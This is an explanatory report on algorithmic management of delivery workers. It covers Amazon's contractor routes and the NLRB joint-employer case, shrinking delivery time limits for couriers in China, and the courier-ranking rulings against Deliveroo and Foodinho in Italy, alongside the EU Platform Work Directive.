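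The drivers worked for three contractors, but L&I fined only Amazon, reasoning that Amazon had created the hazard and the contractors had no power to correct it. The fine was $6,000. Amazon appealed, and no ruling appears to be public. The state's separate case over warehouse work, including an earlier citation in Sumner, failed in 2024.

The 2023 citation covered only the loading of vans, not the number of stops on a route or whether drivers had time for breaks.

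### The operator that is not the employer

Amazon chooses the objective function for the routes, but the contractor is the legal employer and has to answer for injuries, wages and complaints. L&I dealt directly with this gap, which other regulators find harder to close. In the invented comparison of 92 and 100 routes, the operator preferred the longer routes when someone else paid enough of the cost of injuries, and subcontracting can create that situation. José Huerta, a driver and Teamsters organiser in New York, told Wuthmann that after an accident Amazon and the contractor "just blame each other".

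A contractor that works only for Amazon has little bargaining power to demand more money for dangerous routes. Amazon replies that contractors are free to find other customers, that most are profitable and that fewer than 10% leave voluntarily each year. Owners who borrowed to buy into the business may stay even when they dislike the terms.

Closer control is not always worse for safety. Amazon leaves much of the oversight of its long-haul freight carriers to a federal agency. Those carriers usually had double the violation rates of other carriers for offences such as speeding and texting, according to CBS News' *Amazon brushed off internal warnings about worker injuries, Senate probe finds*. Amazon disputes the analysis. A legal test that makes a company liable once it exercises control could therefore discourage it from supervising safety, unless the law also holds it responsible for the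 pace it sets.

### The Palmdale joint-employer case

Under American labour law, two companies can be joint employers if both control the same workers' working conditions. A joint employer is liable for mistreatment and must bargain with the workers' union. In April 2023, Ervin recognised the Teamsters as his drivers' union, but Amazon refused to bargain. Prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this law, alleged in September 2024 that Amazon was a joint employer (*Order Consolidating Cases, Consolidated Complaint, and Notice of Hearing*).

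When the trial opened in September 2025, a prosecutor said that Amazon "controls every minute of the drivers' day", according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Battles Claims of 'Control' Over Contract Drivers*. Amazon refused to hand over documents on the joint-employer issue and called the request a "fishing expedition". The American Prospect's *Amazon Trump's NLRB So Happy Together* (2026), a commentary by a journalist who attended, describes Ervin identifying dozens of Amazon documents he had followed but had not helped to write, covering lateness, bonuses and other matters.

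Amazon argued that its contract standards are common in the delivery industry and that Ervin was free to raise wages with his own money. It also had a good answer to the charge that it dropped Ervin because of the union, since the NLRB's complaint dates the notice ending his contract to 14 April 2023, six days before he recognised the Teamsters. The American Prospect's account reverses this order. The dates do not fully settle the matter, because the drivers had circulated a petition in 2022 and Amazon cut the firm's routes from 20 May 2023, after Ervin had recognised the union.

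In April 2026, the NLRB's new general counsel, Crystal Carey, who had previously represented Amazon as a private lawyer, settled with the company despite the union's objections. Amazon agreed to pay two weeks' wages to an estimated 84 drivers and dispatchers, a total of about $250,000 according to FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB* (2026). Under the settlement, Amazon does not admit to being a joint employer. The judge approved it in May.

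Amazon then said, correctly, that none of the Teamsters' claims "were found to be true", but the proceedings before the judge ended without a ruling on whether Amazon was the drivers' employer. The union asked the board to hear an appeal, and the case was still open that summer, according to the NLRB docket *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc* (2023). In June, Carey's office offered Amazon a second settlement with a clause protecting it from joint-employer liability. In September, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to her that both settlements appeared to contradict her office's guidance on such clauses.

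### New York's Delivery Protection Act

The Teamsters have since made New York the focus of their campaign, as Law360's *NYC In Spotlight Of Teamsters Latest Amazon Push* reports. The city's proposed Delivery Protection Act would require companies like Amazon to employ their delivery workers directly, which would remove the need to prove joint control. Chicago has a similar bill. By mid-November 2026, the New York bill had 35 co-sponsors, well over half the council, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani had promised to sign it. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said her staff was revising it to address legal concerns.

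Amazon says the bill would put more than 5,000 contractors' jobs at risk and could force it to move delivery operations out of the city. It has also warned customers that delivery could cost more, according to CBS News' *New York City Council, Amazon clash over proposed labor bill* (2026). A lobbying group that Amazon funds has spent over $8 million against the bill this year. Some drivers oppose it too. Gabrielly Sierra-Moreno told Wuthmann that she likes knowing her boss personally and being able to speak Spanish with her. Other drivers said their contractors sent them out in vans with faulty brakes or doors that wouldn't close.

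The bill's backers expect direct employment to improve safety, but it would not by itself shorten routes. Drivers' injuries would count in Amazon's own records and insurance costs, and a union could bargain with the company that plans the stops. Moving depots out of the city could leave drivers worse off. If the trip to the delivery area took 20 minutes longer each way, the invented driver would lose enough time for about 17 stops, and Amazon would have to shorten the routes or give drivers less time at each door.

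## Delivery time limits for food couriers in China

Food couriers in China get a separate deadline for every meal, whereas Amazon's drivers get a route for the whole day. Software sets each deadline using predictions based partly on earlier deliveries, so couriers who hurry may shorten later deadlines. Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, which now operates as Taobao Flash Sale, dominated the business in 2020, when these limits became a public issue. Meituan had 64.6% of the market in the first half of 2019, and each platform counted about 3 million couriers.

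The best-known account of the limits is Lai Youxuan's 2020 investigation for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery riders, trapped in the system"). Over almost six months, the magazine interviewed about 30 couriers, as well as station managers and researchers. Both platforms' algorithm teams refused to discuss the software, so the article's explanation of how the limits work relies on couriers and on public statements by the companies' engineers.

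### How the platforms set a limit

When a customer orders, a learned model predicts how long the order will take to arrive. *STTM* (2024), a paper on delivery forecasting, describes Ele.me's version as a simple neural network that uses many logistics features. Meituan's engineers built a separate model to predict how long a restaurant needs to prepare the food. The platform gives the courier a deadline based on such predictions.

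Cooking time is especially hard to predict. Wang Shengyao, a senior algorithm specialist at Meituan, wrote that even records of completed orders rarely show how long the restaurant took. One courier told *Renwu* that he had waited 40 minutes for a soup that the kitchen hadn't started when he arrived. Lifts are another problem. Meituan said its system analysed how long couriers take to reach high and low floors, but at a 74-storey tower in Chongqing, couriers had to share one goods lift and could wait more than ten minutes in each direction.

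The dispatch software usually sends couriers three or five orders at a time. Five orders mean ten stops, and since the courier has to collect each meal before delivering it, there are 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 possible sequences, close to the 110,000 that Wang gave at a conference in 2019. In 2017, Meituan's engineers wrote that better algorithms let four couriers deliver what had previously taken five.

When couriers carry several orders at once, a delay to one can also delay the others. Couriers interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said they could report a slow restaurant twice and gain six minutes each time. The extra minutes applied only to that restaurant's order, and the other meals in the bag kept their original deadlines.

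Couriers could not legally follow some of the planned routes. Meituan's navigation sometimes used walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. One courier's screenshot showed almost two kilometres of riding against traffic. Another courier rode seven kilometres for an order that the system had measured as five.

### What lateness cost

Gig couriers, who chose their own orders, lost half the delivery fee if they were even one second late. Full-time couriers worked fixed shifts at a delivery station, and the platform judged them on their on-time rate. A Meituan courier in Hunan said he lost 0.1 yuan on every order if his rate fell below 98%, and 0.2 yuan if it fell below 97%, which comes to 200 yuan a month at 1,000 orders. If more than 3% of a station's orders were late, the platform could cut the station's rate per order, which reduced the pay of managers as well as couriers.

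Gig couriers owed the whole fine as soon as an order was late, whereas the lateness penalty in a typical routing formula grows with every minute. A courier who was one minute behind therefore had a strong reason to run a red light, while one who was already ten minutes late had nothing more to lose from the fine.

Customers' ratings added to the pressure on full-time couriers, and the app sometimes showed customers an earlier delivery time than it showed the courier. One courier who was arguing with a customer compared phones and found a ten-minute difference. Restaurants could rate couriers, but couriers could not rate restaurants, so a slow kitchen faced no penalty for the delay it caused.

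### Shorter limits and traffic injuries

A former Meituan station manager told *Renwu* that the longest limit for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me courier in Beijing saw the limit for two kilometres drop from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. These are individual recollections, but they are consistent with industry data, which show that the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

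| Place and period | Reported traffic harm |
|---|---|
| Shanghai, first half of 2017 | One food courier killed or injured every 2.5 days |
| Shanghai, all of 2017 | 117 accidents involving parcel or food delivery, with 9 people killed and 134 injured |
| Shenzhen, three months of 2017 | 12 food couriers killed or injured |
| Chengdu, seven months of 2018 | 196 accidents involving food couriers, with 155 people killed or injured |

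The full-year Shanghai figures come from Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), and the others come from the magazine *Renwu*, which took them from traffic police. The full-year count, which includes parcel delivery, works out at about one casualty every 2.6 days. This is close to *Renwu*'s half-year rate, so that rate may also cover more than food couriers. *Renwu* describes the Chengdu figure as about one casualty a day, but 155 in seven months is closer to three every four days.

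None of these counts shows that the limits caused the injuries, because the platforms were growing quickly and more couriers would have had more accidents under any limit. The police would need to compare accidents per million orders before and after a limit was shortened. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had spoken to nearly 100 couriers, told *Renwu* that shorter limits were certainly the main cause. The couriers' accounts support her. One estimated that riding against traffic saved him five minutes per order, and another estimated that he would deliver half as many orders if he obeyed every rule.

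### From 40 minutes to 29

Sun also explained how couriers' haste could shorten the limits. The platform records every trip, so when couriers speed up to avoid penalties, their faster trips become training data and the model predicts shorter times for later orders. The ratchet in Amazon's warehouses works in a similar way.

Suppose that the limit for an order is 40 minutes. Couriers can't plan to arrive exactly on time because kitchens and lifts are unpredictable, so they hurry and take 36 minutes on average, 10% less. The platform then retrains its model and makes that average the new limit. If couriers keep beating the limit by 10%, it becomes 36 minutes, then 32.4, then 29.2. After n rounds it is

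Lₙ = 40 × 0.9ⁿ

In this invented example, the courier has to ride five kilometres and needs 15 minutes for the kitchen, the lift and the handover.

| Round | Limit (minutes) | Left for riding (minutes) | Average speed needed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 32.4 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 14.2 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Chinese standards cap electric bicycles at 25 km/h, and a courier who stops at red lights might average 15 km/h in a city. At that speed, a courier can still arrive on time after the first cut to the time limit. From the second cut onwards, couriers have to speed or run lights. By the fourth, they would have to average more than 25 km/h, so they would be speeding even if they never stopped. Most of the couriers' bikes that *Renwu* came across could go fast enough, reaching about 40 km/h.

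Couriers held to a strict lateness standard have to leave a wide margin. If trip times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four minutes, a courier who may be late on only 3% of orders has to average about 7.5 minutes less than the limit. If the platform then sets the next limit at the average trip time, the limit falls even if no courier wants to ride faster than necessary. It stops falling when couriers can no longer beat it, and by then it is close to the fastest time they are willing to risk.

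Sun's explanation is plausible, but only the platforms' records could show how much of the real decline came from this loop and how much from other causes. The station manager said Meituan had notified him of each speed-up, which sounds more like a management decision than a model changing on its own. Denser orders and better bundling can also shorten deliveries without faster riding.

### A floor at lawful speed

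A platform can stop the fall by calculating a minimum time that does not depend on past trips. In the example, five kilometres at 15 km/h take 20 minutes, and the other tasks take 15, so the floor F is 35 minutes. The rule becomes

Lₙ₊₁ = max(0.9 × Lₙ, F)

The limit now falls from 40 minutes to 36, then to 35, where it stays. Couriers may still finish in 31.5 minutes, but finishing that fast no longer shortens anyone's deadline.

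A minimum time limit works only if the platform calculates it from a lawful speed and a route that a bike can legally take. For the courier who rode seven kilometres when the system had measured five, a minimum based on the system's distance would have been eight minutes too short. When the platform bundles orders, engineers would also have to add time for detours to other customers. Couriers paid per order would still have a reason to speed, because they earn more by finishing sooner.

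In September 2021, Meituan disclosed new details of how it set delivery times, as Caixin reported in *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). The company said it calculated several estimates for each order and used the longest. This protects couriers if at least one of the estimates doesn't depend on how fast they have been riding. If all of them come from past trips, they can all get shorter as couriers ride faster.

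### Concessions and rules, 2020 to 2022

The platforms responded to *Renwu* within days. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of flexibility, and longer limits or a halt to orders in bad weather. The introduction to Chuang's English translation, *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), notes that critics accused Ele.me of shifting its responsibility to customers, and that couriers still complained about Meituan's unrealistic routes. Eight extra minutes would undo the first two cuts in the invented example, but without a minimum time limit, the limit could start falling again.

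In July 2021, China's market regulator and six other agencies issued guidance on couriers' pay, insurance and deadlines. They told platforms to relax time limits and to "take the middle" when assessing couriers instead of using the "strictest algorithm". The middle is a better standard than the fastest trips, but limits based on it can still keep getting shorter, because when nearly everyone has to beat the limit, the middle trip is also shorter than the limit.

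More than a dozen couriers told the news agency AFP that little had changed by that November. Seow and Zhang (2021) describe one who delivered a meal exactly on time, but a glitch recorded him as late and the app fined him half of his earnings.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover software that dispatches work, and require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest. Platforms must also improve their systems for allocating orders, calculating pay, setting hours and applying penalties. The rules gave regulators a legal basis that the guidance lacked, but they set no minimum time for a delivery.

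### The end of late fines

In 2022, Meituan began a trial that replaced fines for full-time couriers with a "service star" rating. In December 2024, it promised to end late fines for all couriers within a year. By then, the points system already covered full-time couriers in 80 cities, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). For gig couriers, a trial in the city of Quanzhou grew into a points card modelled on China's driving licence, on which drivers lose points for offences.

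*骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人，新业态劳动者权益保障迎来关键分水岭* (赵, 2026) reports that the card now covers the whole country. It is less clear whether Meituan met its deadline. In June 2026 the company said it had reached national coverage in 2025, but that month it also listed ending late fines among the measures it would carry out, and in November a local news site described national coverage as recent.

On 26 November 2026, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, announced that 18 platforms had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms covering more than 25 million workers. Under these agreements, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale have ended late fines altogether. Some of the other changes are still plans or trials:

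| Change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No late fines at Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale | In force, according to the union federation |
| Forced log-off after 12 hours at Meituan | In force, according to Meituan |
| Adding red-light waits back to the limit | On trial in Suzhou, promised for parts of Beijing |
| Extra time for complicated deliveries and extra pay for difficult ones | Meituan says it is exploring both |
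| Agreements for local branches and contractors | Planned |

Other delivery companies still fine couriers for late deliveries. *企业与骑手坐下来谈 超时扣款能“挣”回来* (深圳新闻网, 2026) reports that SF Intra-city kept its late fines but agreed to let couriers earn them back by completing compliance tasks, and to waive them when the delay was not the courier's fault. A grocery courier for Sam's Club told 虎嗅网 that he lost 200 yuan for being ten minutes late and would lose 400 the next time, dozens of times the usual delivery fee.

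A researcher at Meituan's own institute says the company has also held 11 rounds of disclosure on how it assigns orders, sets prices and applies penalties, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Government guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear from unions and workers' representatives when they change how they estimate delivery times. Couriers could use these consultations to ask for a limit on how short delivery times can be.

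### Points instead of fines

Under Meituan's card, couriers who are often late and lose too many points must take training or temporarily stop receiving orders. Taobao Flash Sale deducts at most two points for a late order and pays bonuses to couriers with high scores. Lateness can therefore still reduce a courier's income, but less directly.

A suspension could cost a courier more than the old fines. A gig courier delivering 40 orders a day at 6.5 yuan each would earn 260 yuan, so a one-day suspension would cost as much as 80 of the old 3.25-yuan fines for late orders. Couriers who are rarely late gain from the change, while those who lose a day's work after fewer than 80 late orders are worse off. Xu Saiya's *取消超时扣款折射治理温度* (2026), a commentary on a Hunan news site, warns that couriers will remain under hidden pressure unless platforms publish the thresholds for suspension. Xu also worries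 that local stations may ignore agreements signed by head offices.

The first reported results are encouraging. *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (中国宁波网, 2026) reports that in some pilot cities, the share of late orders rose by about 0.8% after fines ended, while complaints fell by 12%. It is unclear from the article who collected the figures or whether the 0.8% is in percentage points. Couriers may have kept up their pace because fines had never been their main reason for hurrying, or because they feared losing points just as much. One courier told the site he no longer panicked at red lights. Another said ending fines made little difference to him and he would prefer five or ten more minutes per order.

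### Red lights and rest

In Suzhou, the traffic police share signal data with Meituan, and since the summer of 2026 the app has extended each courier's deadline by the time they actually spend waiting at red lights. Couriers who run a light get no extra time, so running it no longer helps them meet the deadline. Meituan has also promoted a simpler method that adds the average waiting time at each junction. This method needs less data but protects couriers less well, because those who run the light also get the extra time.

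Couriers now get more time in bad weather, at least in some places. A courier in Tianjin told Xinhua, in *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), that orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes got about 50 minutes in heavy rain.

Meituan tells couriers to rest once they have spent eight hours in a day with orders in hand, and logs them off after 12, according to 凤凰网. A stricter but non-binding national standard from December 2025 recommends a daily maximum of eight hours and a 20-minute pause in new orders after four hours of continuous work. 观察者网's *安徽合肥：外卖员连续送单超4小时，20分钟内将不再派单* (2026) reports that Hefei has since included the 20-minute pause in its own guidelines. Many couriers work for several platforms, so even a strict cap on one app can't stop them from switching to another.

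Hefei also tells platforms to allow for cooking time, traffic and weather in their delivery time limits, and to restrict couriers' orders for three days after three serious traffic offences in a month. Couriers then have less need to break traffic rules, and they lose work if they do so repeatedly. Without longer limits, the penalties would put the whole burden of obeying those rules on the courier.

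### Accidents since the reforms

The most specific accident figure predates the end of fines. In 2021, Suzhou's police and Meituan began sharing data on couriers' traffic behaviour and retraining those who broke the rules. After more than a year, accidents per million orders had fallen by 41%, according to *配送遇红灯计时即暂停，骑手“超时焦虑”迎来新解* (*Workers' Daily*, 2026). Unlike the earlier police figures, this one accounts for growth in orders. But there was no similar city for comparison, so better roads or more experienced couriers could explain part of the fall.

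The same article cites a 2024 survey in which couriers blamed running red lights mainly on inexperience, taking more orders than they could handle and slow restaurants. Ending fines solves none of these problems. Meituan says that it now keeps the hardest orders away from new couriers, and that waiting times fell by 18% at restaurants testing a device that tracks when meals are ready. Shorter waits help couriers only if the platform does not shorten later delivery limits by the time saved.

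Neither platform appears to have published couriers' speeds, hourly pay or accident rates from before and after fines ended. Meituan introduced the points card city by city, so it could compare accidents per million orders between cities that had the card and cities that did not yet have it. It could also publish the average time limit for a three-kilometre delivery each year, which would show whether the limits have stopped falling.

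## Courier ranking in Italy: Deliveroo and Glovo

Couriers can lose work under the points systems that replaced late fines in China, and similar scores have been disputed in Italy since 2019. Deliveroo, a British food-delivery company, and Foodinho, the Italian company of the Spanish platform Glovo, used scores to decide which couriers could book shifts first. In December 2020, a Bologna court held that Deliveroo's system discriminated against strikers because it did not account for why a courier had missed a shift. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, fined both companies in 2021. It fined Foodinho again in 2024, partly over automated decisions that couriers had no effective way to contest.

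### How Deliveroo ranked couriers

Three Bologna branches of CGIL, a national union confederation, sued Deliveroo in December 2019. The judgment, the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), describes a booking system that opened every Monday for the following week. The 15% of couriers with the best scores could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. Later groups could book only the sessions that earlier groups had left.

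Deliveroo's score combined reliability and participation, both calculated over 14 days of work. Reliability fell when a courier booked a session and did not log in during its first 15 minutes. Participation measured how often the courier was available from 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, when most people order.

Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions, said he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. If his experience were typical, 100 couriers would divide the bookable hours like this:

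| Booking opens | Couriers | Hours each | Share of all booked hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 15 | 40 | 56% |
| 15:00 | 25 | 15 | 35% |
| 17:00 | 60 | 1.5 | 8% |

One courier's memory is limited evidence about Italy as a whole, but it fits Deliveroo's own advice to couriers that priority groups had a better chance of getting the hours they wanted. A small change in score could greatly affect the hours a courier could book. Prisco said that a late cancellation cut his reliability from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third. By his figures, that would have reduced his bookable hours by about nine-tenths.

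The judge condemned only Deliveroo's booking system. Commentators often call it Frank, as does the title of IRel's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program that assigned orders and did not use the scores.

### Why ignoring the reason was discriminatory

Under Italian law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intends it. The judge, Chiara Zompì, first established that the law covered this case. A 2019 statute extends anti-discrimination rules to self-employed platform couriers, and Italy's highest court had ruled that protection of "personal beliefs" includes union activity.

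She then looked at the choices open to a courier who had booked a session and wanted to strike. Staying away would lower the courier's reliability score and weaken their access to later work. Logging in on time would protect the score, but the app accepted log-ins only from inside the booked zone, so the courier would have to turn up for work. Cancelling well in advance would also protect the score, but would give Deliveroo time to find a replacement, so the strike would have no effect.

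The system also treated couriers who were ill, or at home with a sick child, like those who had not bothered to come. Zompì held that a neutral rule becomes discriminatory when it treats such different situations the same way. The unions called the program's failure to distinguish between them "blindness", and Deliveroo called it "unconsciousness".

The most damaging evidence came from Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, who testified that the company did correct scores when an accident affected consecutive shifts or when the app crashed. A program simulated the missed session so that the courier kept the old score. Deliveroo could evidently take a courier's reasons for missing a session into account, but chose to do so only in these two cases.

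The effect of late cancellation was one of the few disputed facts. Deliveroo said that couriers could cancel until a session began without affecting their scores. But the company warned on its website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower them, because that day would then count towards the 14 days. Madelli eventually conceded that a late cancellation could lower the participation score, though not the reliability score. Zompì found that it could lower at least the participation score. Deliveroo never showed her the calculation, and she held that against the company.

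### Deliveroo's defence

Deliveroo argued that couriers did not have to use the booking system. It said they could log in without a booking, refuse any order, and log in for a booked session without delivering anything. Zompì replied that logging in without a booking worked only where sessions were still free, and Prisco said he had never found a free session.

Deliveroo had a better argument about fairness to other couriers. Someone who books a session and does not show up takes it from a colleague who wanted it, and past attendance is a sensible proxy for future attendance. The judge objected that the ranking excused no absence, however well documented the reason, but she did not object to rewarding couriers who cancel early. Deliveroo's only justification for excusing no absences was that self-employed people do not have to give reasons.

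The unions' evidence of actual harm was the weakest part of their case. The unions did not have to name a courier who had lost work by striking, because the law also covers potential disadvantage. A union official, Silvia Simoncini, testified that couriers were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future shifts as well as the day's pay. Her testimony shows that couriers were deterred from striking, but not how strongly.

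Deliveroo had stopped using the scores for booking on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the judgment, and asked the judge to close the case. She refused, because the company still denied that the system was discriminatory. She ordered it to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling on its website. The Italian law article *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) describes the decision as probably the first in Europe on algorithmic discrimination.

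### The fines of 2021

*Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Deliveroo for failing to explain its shift algorithm to about 8,000 couriers and for collecting too much data about them. Willkie's *Italian data protection authority imposes €2.5 million fine on food delivery company* (2021) also mentions the company's use of location-tracking software. The authority had inspected Deliveroo in June 2019, when the ranking was still in use.

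A month before the Deliveroo decision, the authority had fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021) put the number of Foodinho's couriers at 19,000. The company ranked them by an "excellence score" that gave the best-placed couriers first choice of shifts. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* lists the weights that inspectors found, and the authority's later investigation found different ones for Florence:

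| Component of the score | 2021 decision | Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work at peak hours | 35% | 17% |
| Missed bookings | not listed | 5% |
| Ratings by restaurants and shops | 5% | not listed |
| "Platform productivity" | 35% | not listed |

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company make fully automated decisions with serious effects on people if a contract requires it, but those people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* reports that Foodinho gave couriers none of these safeguards for either the score or Jarvis, the program that allocated orders. The authority told the company to provide them, to check its algorithms regularly for errors and to prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings.

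A Milan court annulled this decision in April 2022. Italy's highest court reversed the annulment in September 2023, and the decision became final because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court.

### A message to a dead courier

Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery for Glovo. Glovo then sent a message to his account saying it had deactivated the account because he had broken the terms and conditions. Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, opened a new investigation after newspapers reported the message. Its findings are in *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

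An employee had closed Galassi's account so that nobody else could use it. Foodinho called the message about the closure a human error, but the authority found that the software sent the same text after every change of status, whatever the cause. Couriers who could still recover their accounts also received it, and it did not mention that they could.

The investigation also showed that Foodinho rescaled each component of the excellence score so that the lowest-scoring courier in a city got 0 and the highest got 5. A courier with an average rating of 4.8 gets 4 points if colleagues' ratings run from 4.0 to 5.0. If the worst-rated colleagues leave and the lowest rating becomes 4.6, the courier's score falls to 2.5 points even though their own average has not changed. In Amazon's comparison of warehouse workers, a worker's result can also change when only the colleagues' results change. Foodinho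 told the authority in 2024 that it intended to drop the rescaling.

Foodinho argued that couriers chose their hours freely. The authority replied that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so a low score could shut a courier out. In November 2023, a Palermo court had also held that three parts of the score were discriminatory: the number of orders delivered, work at peak hours and missed bookings.

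Foodinho's app tracked couriers' locations while it was running in the background and, until August 2023, even when they had not opened it. The company had told them that it tracked them only during deliveries. It had once kept their routes for ten months but could now keep them for up to ten years, which raised the same data minimisation problem as Amazon's scanner records in France. Foodinho also required couriers to verify their identity with selfies, and a failed check could lock them out of the booking calendar. It had suspended the checks for several months because software faults risked blocking people without cause.

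### How much human review took place

Foodinho blocked accounts 53,861 times in 2022 and deactivated 6,369 accounts. It had about 36,500 active couriers that year, so there were roughly three blocks for every two couriers and one deactivation for every six.

Software imposed the blocks automatically, for example when a document had expired, a courier was holding too much cash from customers, or a courier's earnings had reached €5,000. Staff checked whatever the courier supplied before lifting the block. Before a deactivation, the company suspended the account and gave the courier six days to reply by email. If the courier didn't reply, the company closed the account. Otherwise, an operations team considered the answer.

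To prove that people really made these decisions, Foodinho submitted an expert report. The authority found several faults in it:

- The expert searched only for deactivations linked to an operator's email address. Any that the software had carried out by itself could not appear in the results.
- The report counted 3,768 deactivations in just under ten months and treated the modest workload as evidence that people had reviewed them. The authority's figure for the full year was nearly 40% higher per day, and it excluded the blocks.
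- The expert found 198 manual changes to scores and shifts across Italy in a week. These were corrections after the software had acted, and they were few for a fleet of this size.

Some deactivations followed a rule that left the reviewer nothing to decide. For example, when the system detected two shifts booked within a second, it inferred that the courier was using a bot. The authority applied European guidance that a reviewer must have the power and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Foodinho did not show that its checks met that standard. It also gave no evidence that it had properly instructed the outside call-centre staff who deactivated some accounts.

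Appeals against scores were also of little use, because the app did not show couriers which customer or order a rating came from. For instance, a courier who received a bad rating after refusing to climb to a sixth floor could not connect it to the dispute.

Foodinho said that it did not deactivate Italian couriers for handing orders back, but operators had recorded this as a reason for deactivation. Training slides also showed that couriers who handed back every order in a shift lost their "guaranteed" status for that shift, which the authority treated as a loss of work. Italian law forbids platforms to reduce a courier's work for refusing orders.

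The company could not show which decisions a person had examined, so neither couriers nor the authority could tell which were automatic. None of this proves that most of the deactivations were wrong. Some couriers do rent out their accounts or use bots, and blocking someone with an expired document is reasonable.

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million, banned the facial recognition and ordered the company to delete the data. It also required an audit of the algorithms' accuracy and trained reviewers who were free to disregard the software's output. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho said it would not contest the measures, would pay a reduced fine and wanted more time. The authority gave it another 90 days.

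### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union published Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, two days before the authority's 2024 decision, as Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) points out. Several of its rules address practices that the Italian inspectors had found:

| Rule in the directive | Foodinho's practice, 2022–2023 |
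|---|---|
| No collection of data while a person is neither working nor offering to work | The app could track couriers who had not opened it |
| Written notice of automated systems, their main criteria and the weight of each | Privacy notices denied that the company made automated decisions |
| A human must decide to restrict, suspend or close an account | Software blocked accounts by itself |
| Written reasons for such a decision, and a reply within two weeks to a request for review | One standard message for every change of status |

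The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, predict union activity, or infer characteristics such as health or ethnic origin. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or, where necessary, stop using it.

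A separate rule requires platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to safety, including stress and musculoskeletal injury. Platforms may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. Regulators could apply this rule to delivery time limits like those in China, although the directive sets no minimum time. The safety rule protects only people in an employment relationship, whereas the rules on data, notice and review also cover the self-employed. Couriers classed as self-employed may still gain its protection, because the directive presumes employment where the facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the platform rebuts the presumption.

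EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) tracked their progress in April. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had not begun, and O'Byrne's *A practical roadmap for employer compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive* described Irish legislation as still in preparation. It is unclear how many countries met the deadline, or whether Italy did.

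Italy already had some of the directive's protections. Since August 2022, companies have had to tell workers about automated systems that affect hiring, tasks, evaluation or dismissal. In 2023, the government narrowed this duty to "fully" automated systems, and Foodinho argued that its own were only partly automated. The directive also covers systems that support a human decision, so Italy has to widen the duty again to comply. Courts in Turin, Palermo and Milan had already applied employee protections to Foodinho's couriers.

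### Correcting a decision or changing the rule

Human review works best when the software has relied on incorrect information, such as a selfie check that failed because of a fault. Foodinho's 53,861 blocks come to about 148 a day, so two people could review them all at five minutes each. That is enough time to read a document, but not to judge whether a courier committed fraud.

A ranking is harder to repair by reviewing individual cases. Under Deliveroo's rules, only 15% of couriers could book at 11:00, so if a reviewer had excused a sick courier's absence and restored them to the first group, another courier would have moved down to 15:00. Review could have made the order fairer, but it would not have added any hours of work or reduced the reward for being available every weekend.

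Excusing absences for good reasons also reduces couriers' privacy. To excuse strikers and sick couriers individually, a platform has to learn who they are, and couriers may not want to give that information to a company that controls their access to work. Deliveroo could instead have ignored each courier's first few absences without asking for a reason. This would have protected strikers and people with sick children, but it would also have excused some carelessness.

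Deliveroo made a more radical change by giving all couriers access to the calendar on the same terms. This removed the penalty for striking without anyone reviewing individual scores. Equal access has its own problems, since the fastest to book get the best shifts and bots are faster than people. Still, unlike Foodinho's complaint procedure, it changed what the system rewarded.

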